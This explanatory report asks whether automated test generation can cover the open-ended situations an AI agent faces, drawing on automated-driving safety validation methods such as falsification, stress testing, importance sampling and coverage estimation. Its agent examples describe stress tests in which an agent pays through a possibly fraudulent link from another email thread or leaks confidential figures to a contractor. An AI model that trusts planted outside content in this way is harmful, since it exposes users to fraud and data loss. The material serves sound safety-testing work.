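# Can automated search shrink the open-ended space of situations an AI agent may face?

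## What is being searched, and what would it mean to shrink it?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next actions in a loop and carries them out through tools such as an email account or a payment system. Before developers give an agent access to real accounts, they want to know when it will do something harmful. Nobody can write down all of those circumstances, so researchers have built programs that invent test cases, run the agent on them and keep the ones where it causes harm. Developers of automated vehicles have long used similar programs, which vary the traffic and road conditions in simulation until the vehicle does something dangerous. Those developers can list which quantities to vary, but no such list exists for agents, and researchers disagree about how much a search can achieve without one.

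A user might ask an agent with access to a company mailbox to answer an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The mailbox might also hold a second thread containing a forwarded message, possibly from a fraudster, with its own payment link. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this type, in which the agent replied to the right thread but took the link from the wrong one.

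The failure needed several conditions at once. Without the second thread, the same instruction to the same agent would probably have been harmless. A tool that returned links only from the email the agent had just opened would probably have prevented the mistake too. And if a colleague had paid the invoice an hour earlier, even the correct link would have led to a wrong payment. A situation is everything the agent faces in one run: the instructions, the tools, the data, the other parties and the state of the environment. A scenario is a situation that someone has described exactly enough to run as a test. The trajectory is the sequence of model outputs, tool calls and environment responses that follows.

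Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same situation can produce a safe trajectory on one run and an unsafe one on another. A situation is therefore unsafe if the agent behaves unsafely in it often enough to matter, and a single safe run is not enough to show that it is safe.

### The operating domain and the four areas

Engineers of automated driving systems begin by declaring where their system is supposed to work, which they call its operational design domain (ODD). The standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) defines the ODD as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These conditions can concern place, time and surroundings, as well as the vehicle itself, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive. For example, the domain of a motorway driving system might be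 divided roads, daylight and dry weather at up to 130 km/h. Engineers can turn most of these conditions into parameters with ranges. The standard lists the domain as unlimited only at the highest level of automation, a car that drives itself everywhere. A general-purpose agent looks more like that car than like the motorway system.

ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm from a system in which nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as built but fail to recognise an unusual road sign, or the specification may never have mentioned that sign. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers defects in the electronics and software. The invoice agent fits the SOTIF description well because every tool it called did what it should. The 2022 text may change, since ISO began studying the working draft for a second edition in July 2026.

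The standard sorts scenarios by two questions, whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the resulting areas as follows, with "hazardous" where the table has "unsafe":

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

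Developers are supposed to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Search is the tool for Area 3, which contains the unknown unsafe situations. Each test run makes one unknown situation known, and that situation then belongs to Area 1 if the system behaved well or Area 2 if it did not.

That move doesn't change the system, so the agent that took the wrong link will take it again until someone acts on the finding. The standard lists several responses: modifying the system, restricting its functions or handing authority back to a person. For the invoice agent, these would mean retraining it, removing its payment tool or having a human approve each payment. A retrained model may behave differently in situations that the old one handled well, so some of what the developers knew becomes unknown again.

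### Falsification, coverage and the judge

Falsification is the search for any input that makes a system violate a stated safety requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses x for a course of outside events, such as a pedestrian's movements, f(x) for what the system does in response, and ψ for the requirement. Falsification looks for a counterexample, which is an x with f(x) ∉ ψ. For the invoice agent, x would be the request together with the mailbox contents, and ψ might be "pay only through the link in the email that the user named".

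Any counterexample will do, however far-fetched. The survey defines two more demanding tasks beside this one. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the counterexample with the highest probability p(x). Failure probability estimation computes

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

where the expression in braces counts 1 for a run that violates the requirement and 0 for any other, so that the average is the share of runs that fail when events occur as often as p(x) gives. Someone who has worked out how failures are distributed can read the answers to the other two tasks off the result, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out. It does not work in the other direction. One counterexample leaves the probability almost entirely open.

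A long list of counterexamples may not help much either, because they can all be the same problem with different numbers. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the others unexplored.

Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations, categories or parameter combinations that testers have tried. It is easy to compute in a driving example from *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023), where a car travels through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. Dividing the car's range into steps of 10 km/h and the pedestrian's into steps of 1 km/h gives 16 combinations, so testing 12 of them gives 75% coverage. The same 12 tests would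 give a lower figure if the steps were finer, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows how the set was defined. To measure coverage for an AI agent, testers first have to invent such a set.

All of this depends on a judge, the program or model that decides whether a trajectory was unsafe. In driving simulation the judge can be as simple as a check for collisions. For agents it is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues used a small model fine-tuned for the task, with a reported accuracy of 91.5%. If that judge errs equally often on safe and unsafe runs, and the agent fails in 1% of runs, then out of 10,000 runs it would catch about 92 of the 100 real failures and also flag about 840 harmless runs. About nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The choice of judge also changes the results. In one of their email experiments, 56.4% of the generated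 tests were judged unsafe when the fine-tuned model was the judge, and 45.8% when GPT-4.1 was.

### Kinds and mechanisms

Studies of agent failures usually sort them under labels such as "data leak" or "wrong payment". Each label names a failure kind, which is a group of failures that look alike. A failure mechanism is a cause that produces failures in many situations, so removing it removes all of those failures.

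Failures with the same outcome can have different causes. An agent may pay the wrong account because two suppliers had similar names and it picked one without asking, or because the account number changed between lookup and payment. A rule that makes the agent ask when it finds several candidates prevents only the first error. One cause can also lead to different outcomes. In another task from Chen and colleagues, a user wants financial documents forwarded to "the billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent picks whichever comes first. If that is the contractor, confidential figures leave the company. This data leak plausibly has the same cause as the mix-up between suppliers.

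ISO 21448 draws a parallel distinction for vehicles. Its example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the weakness in the perception software is the functional insufficiency. Many signs, in many kinds of light, could trigger the same insufficiency. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) goes part of the way from triggering conditions to the insufficiency behind them. Its method, applied to an unprotected left turn and a pedestrian crossing, looks for a description that fits only courses of events in which the vehicle fails. One such description covers many situations, but engineers still have to work out what to repair.

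Chen and colleagues sort agent failures by five mechanisms:

- ambiguity, where several candidates fit and the agent picks one without checking
- staleness, where a value was right when the agent read it and has changed since
- gap, where something necessary is missing and the agent carries on
- substitution, where the agent finds the right source and uses the wrong item from it
- over-trust, where the agent accepts outside information without checking it

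A language model assigned these labels by reading the test cases, so they are closer to kinds of failure than to underlying causes. To find out whether the failures under a label share a cause, somebody would have to fix the suspected problem and count which failures disappear.

Another part of their work comes closer to such a test. They had a language model turn the failures in three existing benchmarks into short rules beginning "MUST" or "MUST NOT", added the rules to the agent's standing instructions and checked which cases became safe. Between 7 and 20 rules per environment made all its benchmark cases safe. General advice such as "MUST verify all data" did not work. It is doubtful, though, that each rule corresponds to a mechanism. In an environment of drug-related requests, 20 test cases needed 13 rules, which looks more like patching cases one at a time.

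### Four senses of "shrink"

Shrinking the space of unsafe situations could mean, most simply, reducing their number. This definition works when the situations can be counted. It fails for the pedestrian crossing because speed varies continuously, so any range of speeds contains infinitely many values.

Engineers can measure the volume of the parameter space instead. Suppose the car fails to stop whenever it drives faster than 50 km/h and the pedestrian crosses faster than 5 km/h. These unsafe speeds cover one sixteenth of the area spanned by the two ranges. After a repair, the car fails only above 55 and 5.5 km/h, so the unsafe speeds cover one sixty-fourth. The unsafe area is a quarter of what it was, although it still contains infinitely many pairs of speeds. An agent's situations have no obvious volume to measure, because nobody knows how to assign a length to a dimension such as the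 wording of an email.

A third sense weighs situations by how often the system meets them. The unsafe corner hardly matters on a street where cars rarely reach 50 km/h but matters a great deal on one where many drivers speed, even though its volume is the same on both. Release decisions under ISO 21448 use this sense, since they require the chance of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour to be small enough. The standard also aims to minimise the set of such scenarios, but Birkemeyer and colleagues found no method in it for determining the size of that set, either by number or by probability of occurrence. They found 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk instead. They add that having fewer hazardous scenarios lowers the risk, but this is true only if drivers would have met the scenarios that were removed.

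ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a rare failure that empties a bank account can outweigh a common one that misfiles a newsletter. The probability of failure also depends on how the agent is used. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, but an agent that reads email from strangers has to cope with them. If a fraudster learns that a second payment link works, he will send more of them, and the agent will be more likely to fail even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

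The last sense counts the failure mechanisms that remain.

An invented example shows how far these measures diverge. An agent has exactly three failure mechanisms, which cause failures in 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of runs. No run has more than one of these failures, so the agent fails in 1.11% of runs. Each mechanism covers a practically unlimited number of situations, because anyone can keep rewording an email or renaming a supplier. The situations are finite in number, since a model reads only a limited length of text, but testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them.

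| | At the start | Without the 1% mechanism | Without the 0.01% mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of unsafe situations | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Parameter volume | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Probability that a run fails | 1.11% | 0.11% | 1.10% |
| Mechanisms left | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the first mechanism makes the agent ten times safer per run, but the count of unsafe situations would not change. The count of mechanisms falls by one whether the first or the third is removed, but removing the third leaves the agent about as dangerous as before.

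These sums assume that the mechanisms do not overlap. If the first mechanism also affected every run that the second one spoils, the agent's initial failure rate would be 1.01%. Removing the first would still leave 0.11%, because the second would still spoil its share of those runs. In ordinary use the first mechanism appears about once in 100 runs and the third about once in 10,000, so a search program is most useful if it can find the third in far fewer than 10,000 runs. A real developer also would not know in advance that there are three mechanisms.

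### Two opposed positions

One position is that coverage is meaningless for an agent. A coverage percentage has to be measured against a total, and the situations an agent may face have no agreed list and no end. Chen and colleagues themselves call the space of possible unsafe interactions unbounded and do not claim absolute completeness. On this view, a high coverage figure describes only the list of situations the testers happened to write.

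The opposite position is that failures come from a few mechanisms, each of which operates in many situations, so the number of situations is the wrong thing to count. On this view, a search needs to find each mechanism only once, anywhere in the space, to give developers a chance of removing it.

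## How do falsification tools search a driving domain?

Driving an automated car and counting its accidents is the most direct way to test whether it is safe. But fatal accidents are so rare that a car could drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this test would require.

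They took the American death rate of 2013 as their benchmark, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability that a car with this death rate gets through one mile without a death, it gets through n miles with probability Rⁿ. Once Rⁿ has fallen to 5%, luck is a poor explanation for a clean record, and the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as the benchmark. For a confidence level C, the distance is

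n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

which comes to 275 million miles, or about 440 million kilometres. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years, and the calculation assumes that nobody dies in all that time.

Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% takes much longer, because the tester has to wait for about 96 deaths. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive the required 8.8 billion miles (14 billion kilometres). It would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that the car is 20% safer than human drivers, if it is.

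Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote, while the robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the distance in the first calculation. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so we can't tell from it whether the cars have passed that test. The company reports 95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. A large difference in a fairly common event takes far fewer miles to establish than a small difference in deaths. But Waymo had to put the cars on the road to collect these miles, and developers want to know about dangerous behaviour before they do that.

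### From a sentence to a test case

Most miles are uneventful, so a tester who can choose the situations should learn more per mile. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed deliberately varying the scenarios and distinguished three levels of detail for describing them.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words. In one of the paper's examples, a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. Safety experts can discuss such a description when they list the hazards of a planned system. The vocabulary depends on the system. Scenarios for a system that drives on motorways require words for the shape of the road, the other traffic and the weather, whereas scenarios for one that parks cars in a garage require words for the layout of the building and may not require any for the weather.

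A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario gives every variable a single value, and a simulator can run only concrete scenarios. *SceML* (2021) goes through all three levels for a car that turns right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street. The logical scenario has a lane width of 2.5 to 3.5 metres, a car speed of 1.0 to 2.0 m/s and a bicycle speed of 0.8 to 1.2 m/s. One concrete scenario within it has a lane 3.0 metres wide, the car at 1.3 m/s and the bicycle at 1.0 m/s. A concrete scenario does not determine the outcome because, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out, it does not specify how the tested car behaves.

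The number of concrete scenarios depends on how many variables there are, how wide their ranges are and how finely engineers divide those ranges, according to *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023). The paper also mentions a fourth level, the abstract scenario, which some researchers place between the functional and logical levels. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) reports that a car manufacturer used a UN regulation to specify logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system.

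*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) applies the same levels to the whole operational design domain. Engineers can describe the domain first in words and then as variables with ranges. A program can then search it, but anything they did not turn into a variable keeps the same value in every test, however long the search runs.

Engineers sort these variables into layers so that they can describe the road, the traffic and the weather separately. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) traces the practice to a four-layer model, which several groups later extended. With layers, a tester can keep the road and the weather fixed while varying the traffic, or repeat all the traffic cases in rain. The layers still have to be consistent with each other, since a test with thick snow on the road at 30 °C would waste computing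 time.

### A car that cuts in

Suppose engineers are testing a motorway driving system in an invented but typical scenario: a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. They choose three variables. One is the speed of the automated car, which engineers call the ego vehicle. Another is the gap between the two cars at the moment of the cut-in, and the last is the relative speed, meaning how much faster the ego vehicle is travelling. Each variable gets ten values:

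- ego speed from 20 to 38 m/s in steps of 2 (72 to 137 km/h)
- gap from 10 to 55 metres in steps of 5
- relative speed from 1 to 10 m/s in steps of 1

This gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 concrete scenarios. If the engineers add three more variables with ten values each, such as road grip, rain strength and the sharpness of the swerve, they have a million. At one minute of computing per simulation, the smaller set takes 17 hours and the larger one almost two years.

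To avoid running every scenario, engineers need a number for how close each run came to a collision. A common choice is the time to collision, the gap divided by the relative speed. It gives the seconds left before impact if neither car changes its speed. For example, a gap of 40 metres and a relative speed of 4 m/s give 10 seconds. The value changes while the car brakes, so the search uses the smallest value in the whole run and counts a collision as zero.

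Assume that the ego vehicle takes one second to recognise the other car and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the other car holds its speed. With a relative speed of v, it loses v metres of the gap in the first second and another v²/8 metres while braking. It avoids a collision if the gap is larger than the sum of the two. The search program does not have this formula and sees only the results of the runs:

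| Run | Ego speed | Gap | Relative speed | Smallest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 m/s | 40 m | 4 m/s | 9.0 s |
| 2 | 24 m/s | 40 m | 8 m/s | 4.0 s |
| 3 | 24 m/s | 20 m | 8 m/s | 1.4 s |
| 4 | 24 m/s | 20 m | 10 m/s | 0 (collision) |

The program doubles the relative speed, finds that the result gets worse for the car and keeps the change. It then does the same with the gap. In run 4 the car needed 22.5 metres and had 20. If the program had recorded only whether the cars touched, the first three runs would have given the same result, and it would have had no basis for choosing one direction over another.

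### How the program chooses the next case

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* puts this in general form. Engineers define a cost function c(x) over every possible sequence x of outside events, and the program searches for the x that makes c(x) lowest. It has found a failure once c(x) falls below a set threshold. For collisions, c(x) is often the smallest distance between the two vehicles.

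More complicated requirements need a formal language. One example in the survey is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A program can compute a "robustness" value from a requirement written this way. The value is large while the aircraft are far from breaking the rule, close to zero when they nearly break it, and negative once they have broken it. It can mislead the search when a requirement mixes quantities of different scales, because those with larger numbers dominate.

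Always moving towards a lower cost has a weakness. The program may reach a scenario that is worse than all its neighbours but still safe, and stop there although a collision lies elsewhere in the space. Simulated annealing deals with this by sometimes accepting a step in the wrong direction. It moves from x to a new case x′ with probability

exp(−β[c(x′) − c(x)]),

or with certainty if the new case has the lower cost. With β = 1, a step from a time to collision of 4 seconds to one of 5 seconds has a 37% chance. Evolutionary algorithms keep a whole population of scenarios instead, combine the most dangerous ones and make random changes to the offspring.

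Both approaches can use up many simulations. Bayesian optimisation is more economical when each simulation is slow. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, and for every untested case this model gives a predicted cost and an uncertainty. A simple rule is to run the case with the lowest value of

predicted cost − λ × uncertainty.

Suppose the model predicts 2.0 seconds for one cut-in, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and 3.0 seconds for another, with an uncertainty of 1.0. With λ = 2, the first scores 1.6 (2.0 − 2 × 0.2) and the second scores 1.0 (3.0 − 2 × 1.0). The program runs the second, whose outcome is less certain, because it has the lower score. With λ = 0, it would have run the first. After the run, the program refits the model and chooses again.

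*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* adapts this method to systems whose tests give only a yes or no. The program alternates among cases where the model is most uncertain, cases on the predicted border between safe and unsafe, and cases inside the predicted unsafe region. Its developers tried it on a neural network that detects runways from an approaching aircraft, varying only the angle of approach and the distance. Larger problems are harder for it because the time needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes each refit about eight times slower.

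The survey also covers programs that build a dangerous sequence of events step by step. A rapidly exploring random tree begins with the starting state of the simulation, picks a random target state and finds the state in the tree closest to it. From there it simulates one more step towards the target and adds the result to the tree. This saves work because many sequences begin the same way. One variant starts from a collision and works backwards in time, and it did better than the basic version at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system.

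### Adaptive stress testing

The survey defines three tasks, the easiest of which is finding any failure. The other two, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures happen, require probabilities.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, simulated an automated car that turns left onto a road with other traffic. Every 0.18 seconds, each of the other drivers does one of seven things. The driver carries on as normal with a probability of 97.6%. Speeding up moderately and slowing down moderately have a probability of 1% each. Speeding up hard, slowing down hard, switching the turn signal and changing their mind about turning have a probability of 0.1% each. One other driver and 20 time steps already allow 7²⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 80 million billion.

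Adaptive stress testing handles such sequences with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The learning program plays against the car and controls everything around it. Each training run goes as follows:

1. The program picks a disturbance, such as a hard speed-up by the other driver.
2. The simulator advances by one time step, and the car reacts.
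3. The program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward. This number is close to zero for ordinary behaviour and strongly negative for rare behaviour.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the car fails or the time is up. If the time runs out without a failure, the program receives a large penalty.

The penalty pushes the program towards failures, and the logarithms push it towards likely ones. The logarithms of several probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product, so the program scores highest when it finds the failure with the highest overall probability. Suppose that a crash would follow from either one hard speed-up, with probability 0.001, or two moderate ones, with probability 0.01 each. The hard speed-up adds ln(0.001) = −6.9 to the program's score, and the two moderate ones add 2 × ln(0.01) = −9.2. The program learns to use the hard speed-up because that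 crash is ten times as likely.

Such a result depends on the probabilities the engineers put in. Corso and colleagues had no traffic data on which to base theirs and made larger disturbances rarer. If real drivers speed up hard only a tenth as often as assumed, the two crashes in the example are equally likely.

### Importance sampling

A tester can estimate how often a system fails by drawing situations at random according to their real-world probabilities and counting the failures. This method, called Monte Carlo sampling, is as slow in a simulator as on the road when failures are rare. If a system fails once in a billion runs, the tester needs billions of simulations.

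Importance sampling makes failures more frequent and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws N cases from a different distribution q, in which dangerous cases are common, and runs each of them. The simulator reports which ones failed. The tester then multiplies every failure by its probability under the real distribution p divided by its probability under q, so a failure that q makes a hundred times more common counts for only a hundredth:

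P̂_fail = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}.

As before, the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one in 10,000 cut-ins is very close and very fast. The tester draws half of the test cases from these cut-ins and half from ordinary ones. Each close, fast cut-in then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 300 of them end in a collision over 1,000 runs, the estimated rate is 300 × 0.0002/1,000, or 6 collisions per 100,000 cut-ins. A thousand cut-ins sampled at their natural frequencies would probably have included no collisions.

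The ordinary cut-ins in the same test have a weight of about 2, because the tester drew them half as often as they really occur. One collision among them would raise the estimate from 6 to about 206 per 100,000. A poor choice of q can therefore make the estimate vary widely from one test to the next. If q never produces some dangerous case, the sum leaves out the failures in that case and the estimate is too low.

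*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, published in December 2024, presents a program that learns a suitable q. The program starts by drawing disturbances with their real probabilities. It then keeps the runs that failed or came close to failing, adjusts q to produce more runs like them, and repeats. The distribution depends on the current state of the simulation, so the program can treat a pedestrian at the kerb differently from one in the middle of the road.

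The researchers tested it on four simulated systems: a pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision warning system and an F-16 fighter's system for avoiding the ground. In the crossing simulation, the program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in what the car perceived, over 100 time steps. Failures occur in 5.9 of 100,000 ordinary runs of that simulation, so 50,000 ordinary runs contain about three. Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs. The table gives the average size of each method's error, as a percentage of a reference value from 10 million ordinary runs.

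| Method | Pendulum | Pedestrian crossing | Aircraft warning | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Earlier method with reinforcement learning | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| New method | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The new method had the smallest error on every system. The reference value for the crossing is based on about 590 failures, so it is uncertain by about 4%. The gap between the new method's 9% error and the older methods' 22% or more is much larger than that. However, the car was a simple one that kept its distance using a standard formula. A commercial driving system with cameras and neural networks would need far more computing per run.

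### When a search keeps finding the same failure

Falsifiers tend to converge on one failure and can miss others. Suppose the car in the cut-in example has a second weakness: above 30 m/s, its software takes two seconds instead of one to recognise the other car. With a gap of 20 metres and a relative speed of 8 m/s, the car crashes at an ego speed of 34 m/s but has 4 metres to spare at 24 m/s. The engineers would want to know about this weakness because they can repair it.

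The search in the first table never changed the ego speed because a shorter gap and a higher relative speed were enough to cause a collision, after which the time to collision could not fall any further. If the engineers use impact speed as the objective instead, the search moves toward the shortest gap and the highest relative speed. There the car hits the other one after exactly one second, before it can brake. A two-second reaction time would lead to the same impact, so the search doesn't reveal that the software is slow to react.

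Adaptive stress testing has the same limitation. Corso and colleagues note that it looks for likely failures but does not necessarily explore the range of possible ones. Their own method tries to estimate the distribution of all failures. It works backwards from collisions to compute the probability of a crash from every state of the traffic. Each vehicle has 900 possible states, which gives 810,000 combinations for two vehicles and about 590 trillion for five. To keep the computation manageable, they solve the problem for the automated car and one other vehicle at a time, then train a neural network to combine the answers. In tests with two vehicles and with five, the method found more failures than the simpler methods they compared it with.

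Estimates of failure probability are less accurate when a search misses a failure, and the error can be hard to notice. The pendulum in the 2024 experiment can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method, which also adjusts its sampling distribution towards failures, ended up pushing it in only one direction. Its estimates were on average 54% too low, as expected from a method that finds one of two equally likely failures. They varied by only about 5 percentage points over the ten trials, so a tester who repeated the search would have got nearly the same wrong answer.

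Engineers can partly remedy this by adding a term to the cost function that favours unexplored parts of the space, or by having the program discard new cases that resemble old ones too closely. Both methods need a measure of how similar two cases are. This is simple when three numbers describe each cut-in, though the engineers still have to decide how many metres of gap count as much as 1 m/s of speed.

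### What the search needs

All of these methods draw on the same few ingredients, though not every method needs every one.

| Ingredient | In the cut-in example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters with ranges | ego speed, gap, relative speed | The program has nothing to vary |
| A distance to failure | smallest time to collision | The program has to draw at random or learn from yes-or-no results |
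| A model of how likely disturbances are | how often drivers cut in at each gap and speed | The program can find failures but cannot tell which are likely or how often they occur |
| A simulator | motorway traffic with the car's software in it | Every test needs a real drive |
| A clear failure test | the cars touch | The program cannot recognise a failure when it produces one |

Search methods differ in what they require of the simulator. Methods that choose the whole course of events in advance work with almost any simulator that returns a score at the end of the run. Reinforcement learning requires a simulator that can reset and advance step by step, but it works well even if the same disturbance doesn't always have the same effect. Most tree searches require a simulator that can either resume from a state in the middle of a run or replay the run up to that state with the same result.

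A clear failure test can also be too simple. A program that controls the other drivers can always make one of them swerve into the automated car too late for it to avoid a crash. This counts as a failure under the test in the table, but the engineers have nothing to repair. Some researchers therefore penalize the search more heavily for disturbances in which the other drivers break traffic law, so that it concentrates on crashes the automated car might have prevented.

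## Is a bounded driving domain ever fully covered?

Developers of automated vehicles can't test everything inside a declared domain, because even one restricted to dry motorways in daylight contains infinitely many concrete scenarios. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation and instead calls for test cases that cover all essential scenarios of the original design. Someone must still decide which scenarios are essential.

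Dividing the speeds and gaps into steps makes the number of scenarios finite but still very large. In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) converted the driving distance that a statistical proof of safety would require into a number of scenarios. They also estimated how many scenarios developers could simulate, and the two numbers differed by about a factor of ten.

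A list of scenario categories, such as "another car cuts in", can be finite even though each category contains infinitely many scenarios. Researchers who call a set of scenarios complete therefore usually mean that it contains every category.

### When to stop collecting

The list may still lack a category that nobody thought of. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that testers can always find a new type of scenario, so they need a rule for when to stop. The paper proposes one based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to complete a set of cards if each contains one random card. Here the cards are categories and the packets are recorded scenarios.

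Take a single category that makes up a share p of all traffic scenarios. One recording misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent recordings all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping this at or below 0.05, for 95% confidence of having seen the category, leads to Kalra and Paddock's formula for miles without a death:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A category with p = 0.0001 requires 29,956 recordings, or about 30,000, and a category ten times rarer requires ten times as many.

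It takes longer to find several categories. *ProbTest* (2025), which applies the coupon collector's problem to software testing, gives the exact formula for any number of them. For two categories, the probability that at least one is still missing after n recordings is

(1 − p₁)ⁿ + (1 − p₂)ⁿ − (1 − p₁ − p₂)ⁿ.

The last term is there because the first two both count the case in which both categories are missing. If each has a probability of 0.0001, there is still a 9.7% chance after 30,000 recordings that one is missing, and 95% confidence takes about 37,000. The full formula has a term for every combination of categories, which means more than a million terms for 20 categories. Hauer and colleagues therefore use a simulation:

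1. Estimate from the recordings how often each known category occurs.
2. Add an invented category with a small probability p_new, and scale the others down so that the total is still 1.
3. Draw categories at random until every one has come up, including the invented one, and note the number of draws.
4. Repeat this many times and take the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions.

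If a dataset contains at least that many scenarios, it counts as complete for all categories more frequent than p_new.

This conclusion is too strong if many categories are unknown, because the invented category represents only one of them. Suppose there are 100 unknown categories, each with a probability of 0.0001. After 30,000 recordings, about five will still be missing, and the chance of having seen all 100 is 0.6%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 76,000 recordings. The method also assumes that the recordings are independent, but scenes from one afternoon on one motorway tend to resemble each other.

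### Finer categories need more data

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to highD, a public dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drones. It uses 9,841 scenarios to form the categories and 4,217 others to test them. Each scenario lasts three seconds and shows one vehicle with up to eight others around it.

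A neural network formed the categories. It compresses each scenario into a list of 64 numbers and replaces this list with the nearest entry in a table. All scenarios with the same entry form one category. The network then reconstructs the vehicles' movements from the entry alone, and training adjusts both the network and the table to make the reconstructions more accurate. An earlier network of this type had used only 49 of its 60 entries. The new one moves rarely used entries towards real scenarios during training. It used all the entries in tables of 64 and 128, and 253 of the 256 in the largest.

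The next table gives the number of scenarios each version needed for 95% confidence. The last row is the simple calculation for a single category.

| Categories | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| 3/p | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

In the first column, going from 64 to 128 categories increases the requirement almost eightfold, probably because some of the finer categories contain only one scenario. One scenario in 9,841 is a frequency of about 0.0001, so finding that category again takes about 30,000 draws, even though the testers only asked for new categories above 0.001. In the last column, the invented category is rarer than any known one, and the number of categories hardly matters. This would explain why Hauer and colleagues, working with artificial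 data in 15 and 45 categories, found that the number of categories made no difference.

The figures are approximate, because Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 repetitions where their formula required trillions for the desired precision. If they are right, the 9,841 scenarios were enough for only one of the nine combinations, the one with 64 categories and p_new = 0.001. The sample also contained roughly equal numbers of vehicles about to move left, move right and stay in lane. On a motorway most vehicles stay in lane most of the time, so a category's frequency in this sample may be quite different from its frequency in traffic.

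Using fewer categories requires less data but puts dissimilar scenarios in the same category. The network's reconstruction error on the test scenarios was 4.40 with the smallest table and 2.70 with the largest. However, its predictions of lane changes did not improve with more categories. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable measure yet for choosing the number of categories.

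The choice of features used to define classes can greatly change a coverage figure. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) analysed 113,767 short segments of simulated city driving, 1,104 hours in total. The segments covered 100% of the possible classes when sorted only by road features and the driving related to them. When the classes also took account of other traffic, pedestrians, weather and time of day, the same segments covered 26%, and 3,702 classes never appeared. Some of the missing classes may be impossible, because the total includes combinations that the researchers could not rule out in advance.

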